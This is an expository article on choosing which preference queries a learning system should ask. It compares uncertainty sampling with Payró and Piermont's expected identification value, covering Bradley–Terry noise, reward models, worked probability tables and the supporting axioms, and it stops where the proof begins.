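# Which preference questions should a learning AI system ask? Expected identification value compared with uncertainty sampling

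## How a system learns a utility function from choices

Preference learning uses someone's choices to estimate what they want. Economists do it with choice experiments, in which a subject picks from a menu of goods or gambles. AI developers do it on a much larger scale, to train language models to write replies people like and robots to move in ways people approve of. The procedure is much the same in both fields. A learner (the system or analyst making the estimate) shows some options to a respondent (usually a person, sometimes a model standing in for one). The respondent picks one, and the learner revises its estimate and asks the next question.

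A query is a set of options, usually a pair, that the learner puts to the respondent. There are nearly always far more possible queries than anyone can ask. *Modeling the Modeler* (Payró and Piermont, 2024), an economic theory of how to design choice experiments, starts from the premise that time, cost and computing power limit the analyst to a small set of questions, so she has to decide which ones to ask.

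### What choices can fix

The learner tries to infer a utility function, a rule that assigns each option a number such that the respondent picks the option with the highest number. Machine-learning researchers call it a reward function when they learn it for use in training.

Choices among the options themselves reveal only the order of a respondent's utilities. For example, a respondent with utilities of 10 for option a, 6 for b and 0 for c picks a over b and b over c, but so does someone whose utilities are 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 1 and 0.

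Gambles reveal more. The same respondent might choose between b for certain and a ticket that pays a with probability p and c otherwise. The standard assumption is that people rank gambles by their expected utility. With utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for a, b and c, the ticket is worth 10p, so the respondent switches from b to the ticket once p passes 0.6. This switching point places b three-fifths of the way up from c to a. Doubling all the utilities and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5. The ticket is then worth 5 + 20p, which again overtakes b at p = 0.6. No choice can distinguish the two sets of numbers, so choices fix a utility function at best up to scale and origin, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

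A finite number of answers may not recover a utility function, even if a complete record of all choices would determine it. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) derives conditions under which a finite experiment is enough.

### Three options and six rankings

A small example with three options, a, b and c, shows how an answer changes what the learner knows. The options could be three replies to the same message. Ignoring ties, a respondent can rank them in six ways, written best first: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba. Each ranking represents all the utility functions that put the options in that order.

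Before asking any questions, the learner assigns each ranking a probability, called its prior. With no information about the respondent, it assigns each of the six rankings a probability of one-sixth.

The learner asks about a and b, and the respondent picks a. If respondents never make mistakes, this answer rules out the three rankings that place b above a (bac, bca and cba). The remaining rankings, abc, acb and cab, form the identified set, which is the set of utility functions still consistent with the answers so far. The learner's probabilities after the answer are called the posterior, and here each remaining ranking has a probability of one-third.

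The identified set and the posterior are easy to confuse because they carry the same information when the prior is uniform. With a non-uniform prior, the posterior also reflects how likely the learner thought each remaining ranking was before the answer. Suppose the learner had begun by giving abc a probability of one-half and the other five rankings one-tenth each. The answer "a over b" would still leave the same three rankings, but the posterior would be five-sevenths for abc and one-seventh each for acb and cab.

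Three rankings are still possible. Economists call this partial identification, and it is the normal result of a single answer. In Payró and Piermont's example, a subject turns down a fair gamble, and the analyst learns that the subject dislikes risk but may learn nothing about how strongly.

The learner's next question should depend on the answers it already has. Asking about a and b again would rule out no rankings, since the answer is certain. Asking about b and c might identify the full ranking, because only abc remains if the respondent picks b. If the respondent picks c, both acb and cab remain and the learner needs a third question.

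Real problems have far more than six possible rankings. Sixteen options have about 21 trillion. Learners therefore assume some structure, typically that an option's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes the method for robots. The options are paths the robot could take, the features describe each path, and the unknowns are the weights the respondent puts on those features. Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane, much as "a over b" ruled out half of the six rankings. According to the course, a car trained this way in a driving simulator drove erratically with no answers, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

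### Answers with mistakes in them

People do not always answer the same question the same way. They misread, get tired, or find two options nearly equal. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. Under it the probability that the respondent chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

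where u(x) and u(y) are the two utilities. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal utilities the respondent picks x half the time. A gap of 1 in favour of x raises this to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 5 to 99.3%. Only the gap matters, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, points out, and a wider gap makes the answer more reliable.

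Adding 5 to every utility still changes nothing, but doubling every utility now makes the respondent more consistent, because it doubles the gaps between utilities. So within this model, the scale of the utilities measures how noisy the answers are.

The logistic function gets close to 0 and 1 but never reaches either, and for this reason no ranking is ever wholly ruled out. To update, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each ranking by the probability of the observed answer under that ranking, then rescales so that the results add up to 1. Without mistakes some of these multipliers are zero. Under Bradley–Terry none of them is. To put numbers on it, let the respondent's first choice have utility 2, the second 1 and the last 0. One answer, "a over b", then has these effects:

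| Ranking | Prior | Posterior, no mistakes | Posterior, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 16.7% | 33.3% | 24.4% |
| acb | 16.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| cab | 16.7% | 33.3% | 24.4% |
| bac | 16.7% | 0 | 9.0% |
| bca | 16.7% | 0 | 4.0% |
| cba | 16.7% | 0 | 9.0% |

The three rankings with b above a together keep about 22% of the posterior probability. If the learner repeats the question and gets "a" five times in a row, with each answer drawn independently, their share falls to 0.3%. It never reaches zero, however many times the question is repeated, so the identified set still contains all six rankings and the learner has to work from the posterior. Repeating a question now has some value, whereas it had none when respondents made no mistakes.

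The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, goes through the axioms that justify giving a person a single utility function and argues that essentially none of them holds for the people who label AI outputs. Their preferences drift while they work, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular on complex matters. A respondent who picks a over b, b over c and c over a fits none of the six rankings, so a learner that assumed no mistakes would end up with an empty identified set. Under Bradley–Terry, a respondent whose true ranking is abc, with the utilities above, gives those three answers by chance about 6% of the time. The learner will therefore treat a truly circular preference as noise, which lets it still estimate utilities but may be wrong about the person.

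### Reward models and the price of an answer

A reward model is trained to score outputs in order to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. To build one for a language model, developers collect prompts, have the language model write two replies to each, and ask a respondent which is better. In the Google DeepMind project *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) made theirs by replacing the last layer of a nine-billion-parameter language model with a small component that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its scores, gives a high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. A second stage then trains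 the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes replies with high scores more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. For robots and other agents, the options are short stretches of behaviour, and *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences in control, gives the same logistic formula for them, with a label of one-half for a tie.

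Collecting the answers is the expensive part of learning from choices. People find it much easier to judge which of two replies is better than to write a good one, which is a large part of the method's appeal, but judging at scale still takes a trained workforce. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A smaller contract costs about half a million dollars. The data typically arrives over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Many new teams avoid this expense by having AI models answer instead.

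The number of possible questions is enormous. In one of their set-ups, Asghari and colleagues had the language model write sixteen replies to each prompt and asked a respondent to compare two of them. The respondent was itself a reward model, a larger one trained on real human feedback. Sixteen replies make 120 pairs, so 200,000 training prompts gave 24 million possible queries, of which at most 200,000 would be answered. Some of those pairs are plainly not worth asking about. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, one candidate pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and another was "positive" and "Neutral." Someone choosing between the first two is mostly reporting a taste in wording.

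How much a learner can choose its questions depends on how it is trained. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline training, which uses answers that have already been collected, from online training, in which the learner can collect more answers as it goes and adapt its questions to them. Online training gives the learner the most choice, but a developer with a fixed pool of unlabelled pairs can also choose which ones to send to respondents. According to the Stanford course, well-chosen comparisons could cut labelling costs by 80%.

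### Measuring what the learner does not know

To compare questions, a learner needs some measure of its own ignorance. The most common one is entropy, which is low when the learner's probabilities pile up on a few possibilities and high when they are spread out. In bits, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. One bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. With six equally likely rankings the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. After an error-free "a over b" there are three equally likely rankings and the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the answer was worth exactly one bit. A choice between two options can never be worth more than one bit on average, which is why no method of asking can guarantee the full ranking in two questions. Under the Bradley–Terry posterior in the table the entropy is 2.32 bits. The same answer, once mistakes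 are possible, is worth only about a quarter of a bit.

Entropy treats every distinction between rankings as equally worth making, but a learner that only has to find the respondent's favourite option doesn't need to know the order of the other two. There is therefore more than one way for a learner with a limited budget to rank the queries it could ask. Uncertainty sampling, the usual rule in machine learning, picks the query whose answer the learner can least predict. Expected identification value, the rule that Payró and Piermont derive, scores a query by the value of learning what each answer would reveal.

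## Uncertainty sampling: asking where the prediction is least certain

David Lewis and William Gale proposed uncertainty sampling in 1994 for sorting texts into categories, where the answer to a query is the category a person assigns. For preferences, the learner treats a pair of options as the thing to classify and the respondent's pick as the category. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, give the procedure, which for pairs goes like this:

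1. The learner asks about some pairs picked at random and fits a model to the answers.
2. For every pair left in the pool, the model predicts how likely the respondent is to pick each option.
3. The learner scores each prediction for doubt and asks about the most doubtful pair.
4. It adds the answer to its data, refits the model and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In the experiments, the random start used 100 of the 1,000 answers. Its size matters because the first model determines which questions are asked next.

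### Three scores for doubt

Researchers use three classic scores. Write p₁ for the predicted probability of the likeliest answer and p₂ for that of the runner-up.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂, and a smaller margin means more doubt.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the predicted probabilities of all the possible answers.

Truong's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, compare three queries whose more likely answers have probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. Their least-confidence scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, their margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and their entropies are 0.97, 0.88 and 0.72 bits. The 60% query is the most uncertain by all three measures.

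The three scores always rank pairwise questions in the same order. With only two answers, p₂ equals 1 − p₁, so each score depends only on p₁, and the uncertainty it measures falls as p₁ rises from one-half to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p₁ rises with the gap between the two utilities. A learner with a single fitted reward model therefore asks about the pair with the smallest predicted difference in reward, whichever score it uses.

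With three options on the menu they can disagree, as in this example:

| Menu | Predicted probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48%, 48%, 4% | 0.52 | **0** | 1.20 |
| 2 | 45%, 40%, 15% | **0.55** | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.50** |

Each score picks a different menu (in bold). Margin ignores the third option, so it picks menu 1, where the top two are equally likely. Least confidence depends only on the probability of the most likely option, which is lowest in menu 2. Entropy depends on all three probabilities and picks menu 3, where both of the other options still have a reasonable chance. Most preference data compares only two options at a time, so the choice of score rarely matters in practice.

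### One fitted model or many

The source of the probabilities matters much more. The term "uncertainty sampling" is used for two procedures. In one, the learner fits a single model and uses its predictions without adjustment. In the other, it averages the predictions of many models, weighting each by its posterior probability.

In the three-option example, after one answer of "a over b" under Bradley–Terry, the most probable ranking was acb, with a posterior probability of 29.4%. A learner that keeps only this ranking predicts that the respondent would pick a over b again with probability 88%, a over c with 73% and c over b with 73%. A learner that averages over all six rankings predicts 67%, 58% and 58%. Both would next ask a question involving c, but the first learner's predictions are far too confident because it treats a ranking that is probably wrong as true.

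In other cases the two procedures choose different questions. Suppose that for pair A the learner assigns a 70% probability to a utility gap of 4 in favour of the first option and 30% to a gap of 2 in favour of the second. For pair B, the gap is already known to be 1.2. A single model fitted to the most probable values predicts the answer for A with 98% confidence and for B with 77%, so the learner asks about B, and the answer adds no information. Averaging over the possible gaps lowers the confidence for A to 72%, so the learner asks about A, where it is still uncertain which option is preferred.

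The learner needs a posterior to average over. *Action*, a chapter of Stanford's course on learning from preferences, uses the Laplace approximation when utilities are weighted sums of features. The learner finds the most probable weights and puts a bell curve around them, and each answer narrows the curve by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of either option. This takes little compute with a few dozen features but is much harder with a neural network. With neural networks, the usual substitute is an ensemble, a handful of models trained from different random starting points, whose spread approximates the posterior.

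### Disagreement among models

Averaging leaves one problem unsolved. An average of 50% can mean that every model predicts a toss-up, or that half the models are sure of one answer and half of the other. Take an ensemble of four, each predicting the chance that the respondent picks the first option:

| Pair | Four predictions | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
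| Tie | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Split | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Settled | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The entropy of the average cannot tell the tie from the split. The variance of the predictions can, because it is above zero only where the models disagree. (So can information gain, which is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies.)

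In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons of short clips of behaviour. To choose which comparisons to request, their system drew many pairs of clips, had each reward model in an ensemble predict which clip the person would prefer, and selected the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance across the ensemble. They called this a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They wrote that they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left that to future work.

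*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that variance remained a popular choice in later work, and also lists the average entropy of the ensemble's outputs. If that means the average of the entropies, as in the table, the two scores are close to opposites, because the average entropy puts the tie first and the split last, while variance puts the split first. The scores would then measure different kinds of doubt, and a developer who swapped one for the other would ask quite different questions.

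Disagreement is also less useful when the models in the ensemble are similar. If all four models make the same mistake, the variance is zero and the learner never asks about it. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found no benefit from using ensembles of language models to choose questions rather than choosing them at random.

### The case for the rule

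The single-model version takes very little extra compute, because the learner has to train the reward model anyway and the model scores each reply separately. In Asghari and colleagues' set-up, one score for each of the 3.2 million replies would be enough to rank all 24 million pairs. This version also needs no explicit prior over utility functions, and nobody has to decide what the answers are worth.

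Uncertainty sampling also has some theoretical support, nearly all of it from work on classifiers. The results carry over to pairs when utilities are weighted sums of features. This is because predicting which option is preferred then means classifying the difference between the two options' features, and a tie lies exactly on the boundary between the two classes.

In their paper on data efficiency, Mussmann and Liang divide the number of labels that random sampling needs by the number that uncertainty sampling needs to reach the same error. They prove that, as the number of labels grows, this ratio lies between 1/(4·Err) and 1/(2·Err), where Err is the share of answers that even the best model gets wrong. The saving comes from the factor p(1 − p) in the Laplace approximation, which is 0.25 for an answer predicted at 50% but only 0.0475 for one predicted at 95%. When errors are rare, most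 items are easy to predict, so random sampling uses most of its labels on items that contribute little.

The proof assumes logistic regression with calibrated probabilities, a very large pool, and features that are symmetric about the boundary and vary independently along it and across it. It covers a simplified procedure in which the learner fits a model once to a random sample and then picks items near that model's boundary. On 21 real data sets, the saving also rose with 1/Err (correlation 0.79), and it was at least threefold wherever the error was below 10%.

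The formula gives a much smaller saving for preferences. If the utility gap in a typical pair is 1, even a perfect reward model mispredicts 27% of the answers, and the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.9.

Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, bound the prediction error of a learner that sees items one at a time and asks for a label with probability 1/(1 + μ|s|). Here s is the model's score for the item (for a pair, the predicted difference in reward), and a larger μ makes the learner ask less often. They assume that some linear model classifies every item correctly by at least a fixed margin, and prove that the chance of a wrong prediction is at most a constant divided by n.

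This result is weaker than it sounds, because n counts every item the learner has seen, including those it skipped, and a learner that labels everything has the same rate. The theorem shows that skipping the easy items does not worsen the rate, but the number of labels saved has to be measured by experiment. In one of their simulations, the learner saw 200,000 items and asked for 40,000 labels. When a large enough share of the items violates the margin, the bound gains a term proportional to that share, which more data does not remove. *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound on labels for a related rule that samples by expected loss. The number of labels it needs out of n items grows only with the square root of n. This result also assumes a minimum margin, and the learner must estimate, before seeing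 the answer, how wrong its prediction will be.

For six of Lewis and Gale's ten text categories, a classifier trained on 999 examples chosen by uncertainty sampling did better on average than one trained on all 319,463. Mussmann and Liang (2018) explain this result in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*. Ordinary training minimises a smooth penalty that stands in for the number of mistakes. They prove that uncertainty sampling, on average, moves the model in a direction that reduces a slightly smoothed version of the error rate itself. The proof assumes strong regularisation and a penalty that is exactly linear close to the decision boundary, which the logistic penalty satisfies only approximately.

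The error rate has many local minima, and the theorem guarantees only that the model settles at a point where the slope is zero. Mussmann and Liang built an example with four clusters of points and four local minima, with error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Random sampling ended at about 20%. Uncertainty sampling ended at any of the four, depending on which two labelled points it started from. On most of 22 real data sets, and for most sizes of the random starting set, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than a model trained on all the data. Larger starting sets reduced both the average error and its spread.

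### Near-ties

None of this theory removes the rule's best-known weakness, which is that it favors pairs the respondent has no preference between. If a respondent is indifferent between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", an accurate model predicts 50%, the most uncertain prediction possible. The better the model gets, the more reliably the rule finds such pairs. Averaging over a posterior doesn't help, because the average for a true tie is also 50%.

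Some researchers think a learner should ask about near-ties. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to predict the preferred option correctly in every pair. For this goal, a pair needs no more questions once its utility gap is certainly positive, even if the size of the gap is poorly known. More questions are needed when the gap is known quite precisely but could be on either side of zero. Standard designs that go only by the width of the confidence interval would ask about the first pair instead of the second. Zhao and Jun's methods also take account of where the interval lies, and they needed fewer answers than existing methods on real preference data.

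The argument is right for that goal, but the goal takes many answers to reach when two options are nearly equal. The guarantee assumes that no pair is exactly tied, and the number of answers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest gap. At a gap of 1, about 18 independent answers are enough to distinguish the respondent's choices from coin tosses at the usual 95% confidence level. At a gap of 0.1, the respondent picks the better option only 52.5% of the time, and about 1,500 answers are needed. Ranking that second pair wrongly makes almost no difference to a learner that will use its reward model to write better replies.

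Respondents may also make more mistakes on hard items, as *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) assumes in its model of labellers. The damage from this seems limited. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) added errors to the labels of three data sets, either at random or concentrated on the difficult items. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy, averaged over budgets of 20 to 120 labels. Errors concentrated on difficult items reduced this advantage more than random errors did on only one of the three data sets, and the average advantage never turned negative, even with 30% of labels wrong. However, those difficult items had correct labels, unlike a true tie.

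Choosing items near the boundary can be worse than choosing at random when the model has far more features than labels, as Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) prove in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*. This holds even if every label is correct and the learner knows exactly where the boundary is. In their set-up, one feature determines the answer and the rest are irrelevant. Items near the boundary have almost none of the decisive feature, so the model fits the irrelevant ones instead. Similarly, a reward model trained on replies of nearly equal quality may learn about wording and length instead, though the proof covers only linear models with normally distributed features.

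### Batches and overconfidence

Developers usually send respondents thousands of pairs at once, so the learner has to score all of them before any answers arrive. Uncertainty sampling scores each pair separately, so near-copies of a top-ranked pair also rank near the top. Ten versions of the same question, each predicted at 50%, have a combined score of ten bits, but if the respondent makes no mistakes, the first answer determines the other nine. Learners that work in batches therefore usually need an extra requirement that the queries differ from one another.

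The remaining failure, which mainly affects a single fitted model, is that the rule passes over pairs the model is confidently wrong about. Suppose the model puts the utility gap in some pair at 5 in favour of the wrong option. It then predicts the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence, so the rule ranks the pair near the bottom of the list. *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (Liu and Li, 2023) analyses a learner that asks each query with a probability equal to its uncertainty score. This learner in effect minimises a different loss from the one it was given, because each correction is scaled down by the chance of asking. With least confidence as the score, the badly wrong pair has a 0.7% chance of being asked, and its expected correction is nearly forty times smaller than that of a tied pair.

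When the altered penalty is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, Liu and Li prove an upper bound on the error that is no worse than the corresponding bound for random sampling with the same expected number of labels. The altered penalty is not convex when the logistic penalty is combined with least confidence or entropy. Applying these standard scores to a Bradley–Terry reward model produces this combination, so the guarantee does not cover the most common case in preference learning.

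Averaging over a posterior helps if some of the models in it rank the pair correctly. A safeguard that needs less computation is to keep asking some questions at random throughout, as in the procedure that Mussmann and Liang analyse for their result on label savings.

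## Expected identification value: scoring a question by what its answers would reveal

Payró and Piermont's rule ranks queries by expected identification value. For each possible answer to a query, the learner works out which utility functions would remain, how likely that answer is, and how much it would be worth to narrow the set that far.

### What an answer identifies

Payró and Piermont define an experiment (A, 𝒫) as a menu A, the finite set of options the respondent chooses from, together with a partition 𝒫 of those options into non-overlapping groups called cells. The learner sees only which cell contains the choice. Usually each cell holds one option, so the learner sees the choice itself. Larger cells represent a learner that sees less, such as an online platform that can tell which shop a user visited but not what the user bought.

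Each cell P identifies a set W_P, which contains every utility function for which some option in P is the best on the menu. In the earlier example with three options and six equally likely rankings, a learner that offers all three options and sees the choice will identify {abc, acb}, {bac, bca} or {cab, cba}, each with probability one-third. If it can see only whether the respondent picked a, the cells are {a} and {b, c}, and the second cell, which has probability two-thirds, identifies a set of four rankings.

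In this model respondents never make mistakes, so noisy answers need separate treatment. The prior must also give zero probability to exact ties, because an indifferent respondent could give either answer and the learner could not tell which set they belong to.

Partitions also cover situations that look nothing like a choice from a menu. In one of Payró and Piermont's examples, the subject plays a game against a computer and first decides whether to stay out or go in. If the subject goes in, the computer moves left or right at random. The subject chooses between a and b after left, or between c and d after right. The menu is the subject's eight complete strategies. When the computer moves left, the analyst sees the subject stay out, go in and choose a, or go in and choose b, but never learns what the subject would have done after right. The game is therefore a lottery between two experiments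 that share a menu but differ in what the analyst sees. A series of questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers fits the model in a similar way.

### The formula

The score of an experiment is

F(A, 𝒫) = Σ τ(W_P) μ(W_P)

where the sum runs over the cells of 𝒫. The prior probability that the respondent's utility function lies in W is μ(W), and τ(W), the identification index, is the value the learner places on knowing that it does. If a lottery decides which experiment to run, the score is the average of the scores of the experiments in it.

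The index is subjective because the value of an answer depends on what the analyst will use it for. Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. An analyst who only wants to sort subjects into risk-averse and not risk-averse would value learning "risk averse" as much as learning "the coefficient is between 1.5 and 2", although the second is far more precise. An analyst who has to predict how much insurance the subjects will buy would value the second more.

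Payró and Piermont put only two conditions on the index. Knowing nothing new is worth zero, so τ(U) = 0, where U is the set of all utility functions the learner considers possible. And further information never hurts on average. If the learner already knows that the utility function is in V, and W is a part of V, then

τ(W) μ(W | V) + τ(V∖W) μ(V∖W | V) ≥ τ(V)

where μ(W | V) is the probability of W given V, and V∖W is the rest of V. A particular answer can have a negative value under this condition, as long as the other answers make up for it.

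### Choosing the index

With the entropy index, τ(W) = −log₂ μ(W), less likely answers are worth more. An answer that leaves half the prior probability is worth one bit, and one that leaves an eighth is worth three. The experiment's score is then the expected fall in the entropy of the learner's beliefs, which is the information gain.

A learner testing a hypothesis needs a different index. Let W* be the set of utility functions for which the hypothesis is true. An answer is worth 1 if it settles the hypothesis, meaning that it leaves W wholly inside or wholly outside W*, and 0 otherwise. A question's score is the probability that its answer will settle the hypothesis.

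The decision index is for a learner that will act on the answer. Payró and Piermont describe an employer who wants to promote agents whose preferences resemble her own. Let ξ(x, u) be the payoff from action x when the agent's utility function is u. The value of knowing W is the expected payoff from the best action given W, minus the best expected payoff with no information:

τ(W) = maxₓ E[ξ(x, u) | u in W] − maxₓ E[ξ(x, u)]

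The first expectation has to be conditional on W. *Modeling the Modeler* prints an integral of ξ over W without dividing by μ(W), which can break the rule that information never hurts. Suppose promoting the agent has value 1 whatever the agent's preferences are, so no question is worth asking. The printed formula gives τ(W) = μ(W). Asking nothing then scores 1, while a question with two equally likely answers scores ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, so asking appears to leave the employer worse off. With the conditional expectation, both score 1.

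The table applies the three indices to four experiments on the six equally likely rankings. The hypothesis is that a is the respondent's favourite. The decision is to name the favourite, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. After the answer "a over b", for example, a is the favourite in two of the three remaining rankings, so guessing a is right with probability two-thirds, up from one-third before the answer.

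| Experiment | Entropy (bits) | Test whether a is the favourite | Name the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b? | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| b or c? | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| a, b or c? | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| a, b or c? (learner sees only whether it was a) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Asking for a choice from all three options scores highest in every column, although it ties with the last experiment in the hypothesis column. The rest of the ranking depends on the index. For reducing entropy, asking "b or c?" is better than learning only whether the respondent's favourite is a. For testing the hypothesis, "b or c?" is worthless, while learning whether the favourite is a settles the matter. Expected identification value is therefore a family of rules, and the choice of index determines which one a learner uses.

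### The principles

Payró and Piermont derive the formula from conditions on the learner's preferences between experiments, including lotteries over experiments. They think any rational learner should meet these conditions, whatever it wants to find out. Below, ≽ means "is at least as good as" and ~ means "is exactly as good as".

One of the four axioms, standard in economics, is that the learner ranks lotteries over experiments by expected utility. This means it can give each experiment a number and compare lotteries by their average numbers. Payró and Piermont take the case for this axiom as well known, and the other three are their normative principles.

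**Information Monotonicity.** Seeing more is never worse, so (A, 𝒫) ≽ (A, 𝒬) whenever 𝒫 is finer than 𝒬, meaning that every cell of 𝒫 fits inside a cell of 𝒬. The third row of the table is therefore never below the fourth. The principle leaves most comparisons open. For example, it does not rank "a or b?" against "b or c?", because neither question's answers subdivide the other's.

**Structural Invariance.** The value of an experiment depends only on the sets it can identify. In symbols, (A, 𝒫) ~ (B, 𝒬) whenever the sets W_P for the cells of 𝒫 are the same as the sets W_Q for the cells of 𝒬, ignoring differences that have zero prior probability.

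Payró and Piermont illustrate this with two procedures, each with two menus. The respondent ranks gambles by expected utility, and ½a + ½b is a gamble that gives a or b with equal probability.

- Experiment A offers {a, ½a + ½b, ½a + ½c, ½b + ½c} and then {0.6b + 0.4c, 0.4b + 0.6c}.
- Experiment B offers {a, b, c} and then {⅔a + ⅓b, ⅔a + ⅓c, ⅓a + ⅓b + ⅓c}.

It seems natural to think that the choice between them depends on what the analyst wants to know. It doesn't, as working out the answers for each ranking shows:

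| Ranking | A, first menu | A, second menu | B, first menu | B, second menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | 0.6b + 0.4c | a | ⅔a + ⅓b |
| acb | a | 0.4b + 0.6c | a | ⅔a + ⅓c |
| bac | ½a + ½b | 0.6b + 0.4c | b | ⅔a + ⅓b |
| bca | ½b + ½c | 0.6b + 0.4c | b | ⅓a + ⅓b + ⅓c |
| cab | ½a + ½c | 0.4b + 0.6c | c | ⅔a + ⅓c |
| cba | ½b + ½c | 0.4b + 0.6c | c | ⅓a + ⅓b + ⅓c |

In experiment B, the first menu reveals the respondent's favourite option and the second reveals their least favourite. In both experiments A and B, every ranking produces a different pair of answers, so both identify the full ranking and nothing more. The learner must therefore value them equally, even if a real respondent would find one harder to answer.

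In the model, an experiment is a single menu, but these procedures use two. This makes no difference for an expected-utility respondent. Someone who would pick x from the first menu and y from the second would also pick the 50-50 gamble between x and y from a menu of all such gambles. Choosing once from a menu of four options and once from a menu of two is therefore equivalent to choosing once from a menu of eight.

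Payró and Piermont prove that, for expected-utility respondents, Structural Invariance is equivalent to two simpler, more concrete axioms. Translation Invariance requires that an experiment's value stay the same when every option on the menu is mixed with the same extra gamble. For example, a choice between ½a + ½c and ½b + ½c has the same value as a choice between a and b. Belief Consistency requires that merging a zero-probability cell into another cell make no difference.

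Under **Identification Separability**, the value of what the learner finds out does not depend on what it would have found out from a respondent with a different utility function. Payró and Piermont's example uses the first menu of experiment A. Here, the first half of the menu means a and ½a + ½b, and the second half means ½a + ½c and ½b + ½c.

- In experiment C, a fair coin decides whether the learner sees the exact choice or only which half it came from.
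- In experiment D, a fair coin decides which half the learner sees in detail. If the choice is in that half, the learner sees it exactly. If not, the learner knows only that it was in the other half.

For any respondent, the learner has a 50% chance in both experiments of seeing the exact choice and a 50% chance of seeing only which half contains it. The difference is that in D, whenever the learner sees the exact choice, it would have seen only which half it was in if the respondent had chosen from the other half. Under Identification Separability, this difference is irrelevant, so C and D are equally good. With six equally likely rankings and the entropy index, the two views in C are worth 1.92 bits and 1 bit, an average of 1.46 bits, and each view in D is worth 1.46 bits.

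For the general statement, let B be a part of the menu that is a union of cells in both 𝒫 and 𝒬. Write 𝒫_B𝒬 for the partition that follows 𝒫 inside B and 𝒬 outside it. The axiom is

½(A, 𝒫) + ½(A, 𝒬) ~ ½(A, 𝒫_B𝒬) + ½(A, 𝒬_B𝒫)

Payró and Piermont defend it with two ideas from decision theory. Suppose someone told the learner in advance that the choice would come from the first half of the menu. C and D would then offer an even chance of seeing the choice exactly, so a learner who cares only about what can still happen (consequentialism) would be indifferent between them. The same goes for the second half. A learner whose plans respect the preferences it knows it will have later (dynamic consistency) should therefore be indifferent now.

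The axiom rules out some learners that seem sensible. For example, a cautious learner might judge each view by its worst case, the largest share of the prior that could remain after the answer. It then averages these worst cases over the coin toss. In experiment C, the worst case is one-third for the exact view and one-half for the coarse view, so the average is five-twelfths. In experiment D, it is one-half for both views. This learner prefers C because its average is lower there, so no identification index can describe it.

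### The theorem and its proof

Payró and Piermont's main theorem states that a learner's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axiom and the three principles if and only if some identification index reproduces them through the formula.

The theorem also assumes that the set of available experiments is rich, meaning that it meets two conditions. Whenever an experiment is available, so is any version of it with a coarser view. And for any division of the utility functions into finitely many sets, some available experiment identifies exactly those sets. Choices between a, b and c alone fail the second condition, since no menu separates abc and cba from the other four rankings. Gambles make such divisions possible, because Experiment A identifies the full ranking and a learner could in principle pool its answers in any way. A second theorem shows that for expected-utility respondents, all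 finite menus of gambles, with all partitions, form a rich set if the prior gives ties zero probability. A learner restricted to pairwise questions can still use the formula, but the axioms then constrain fewer comparisons and may not require the formula.

The main proof goes as follows:

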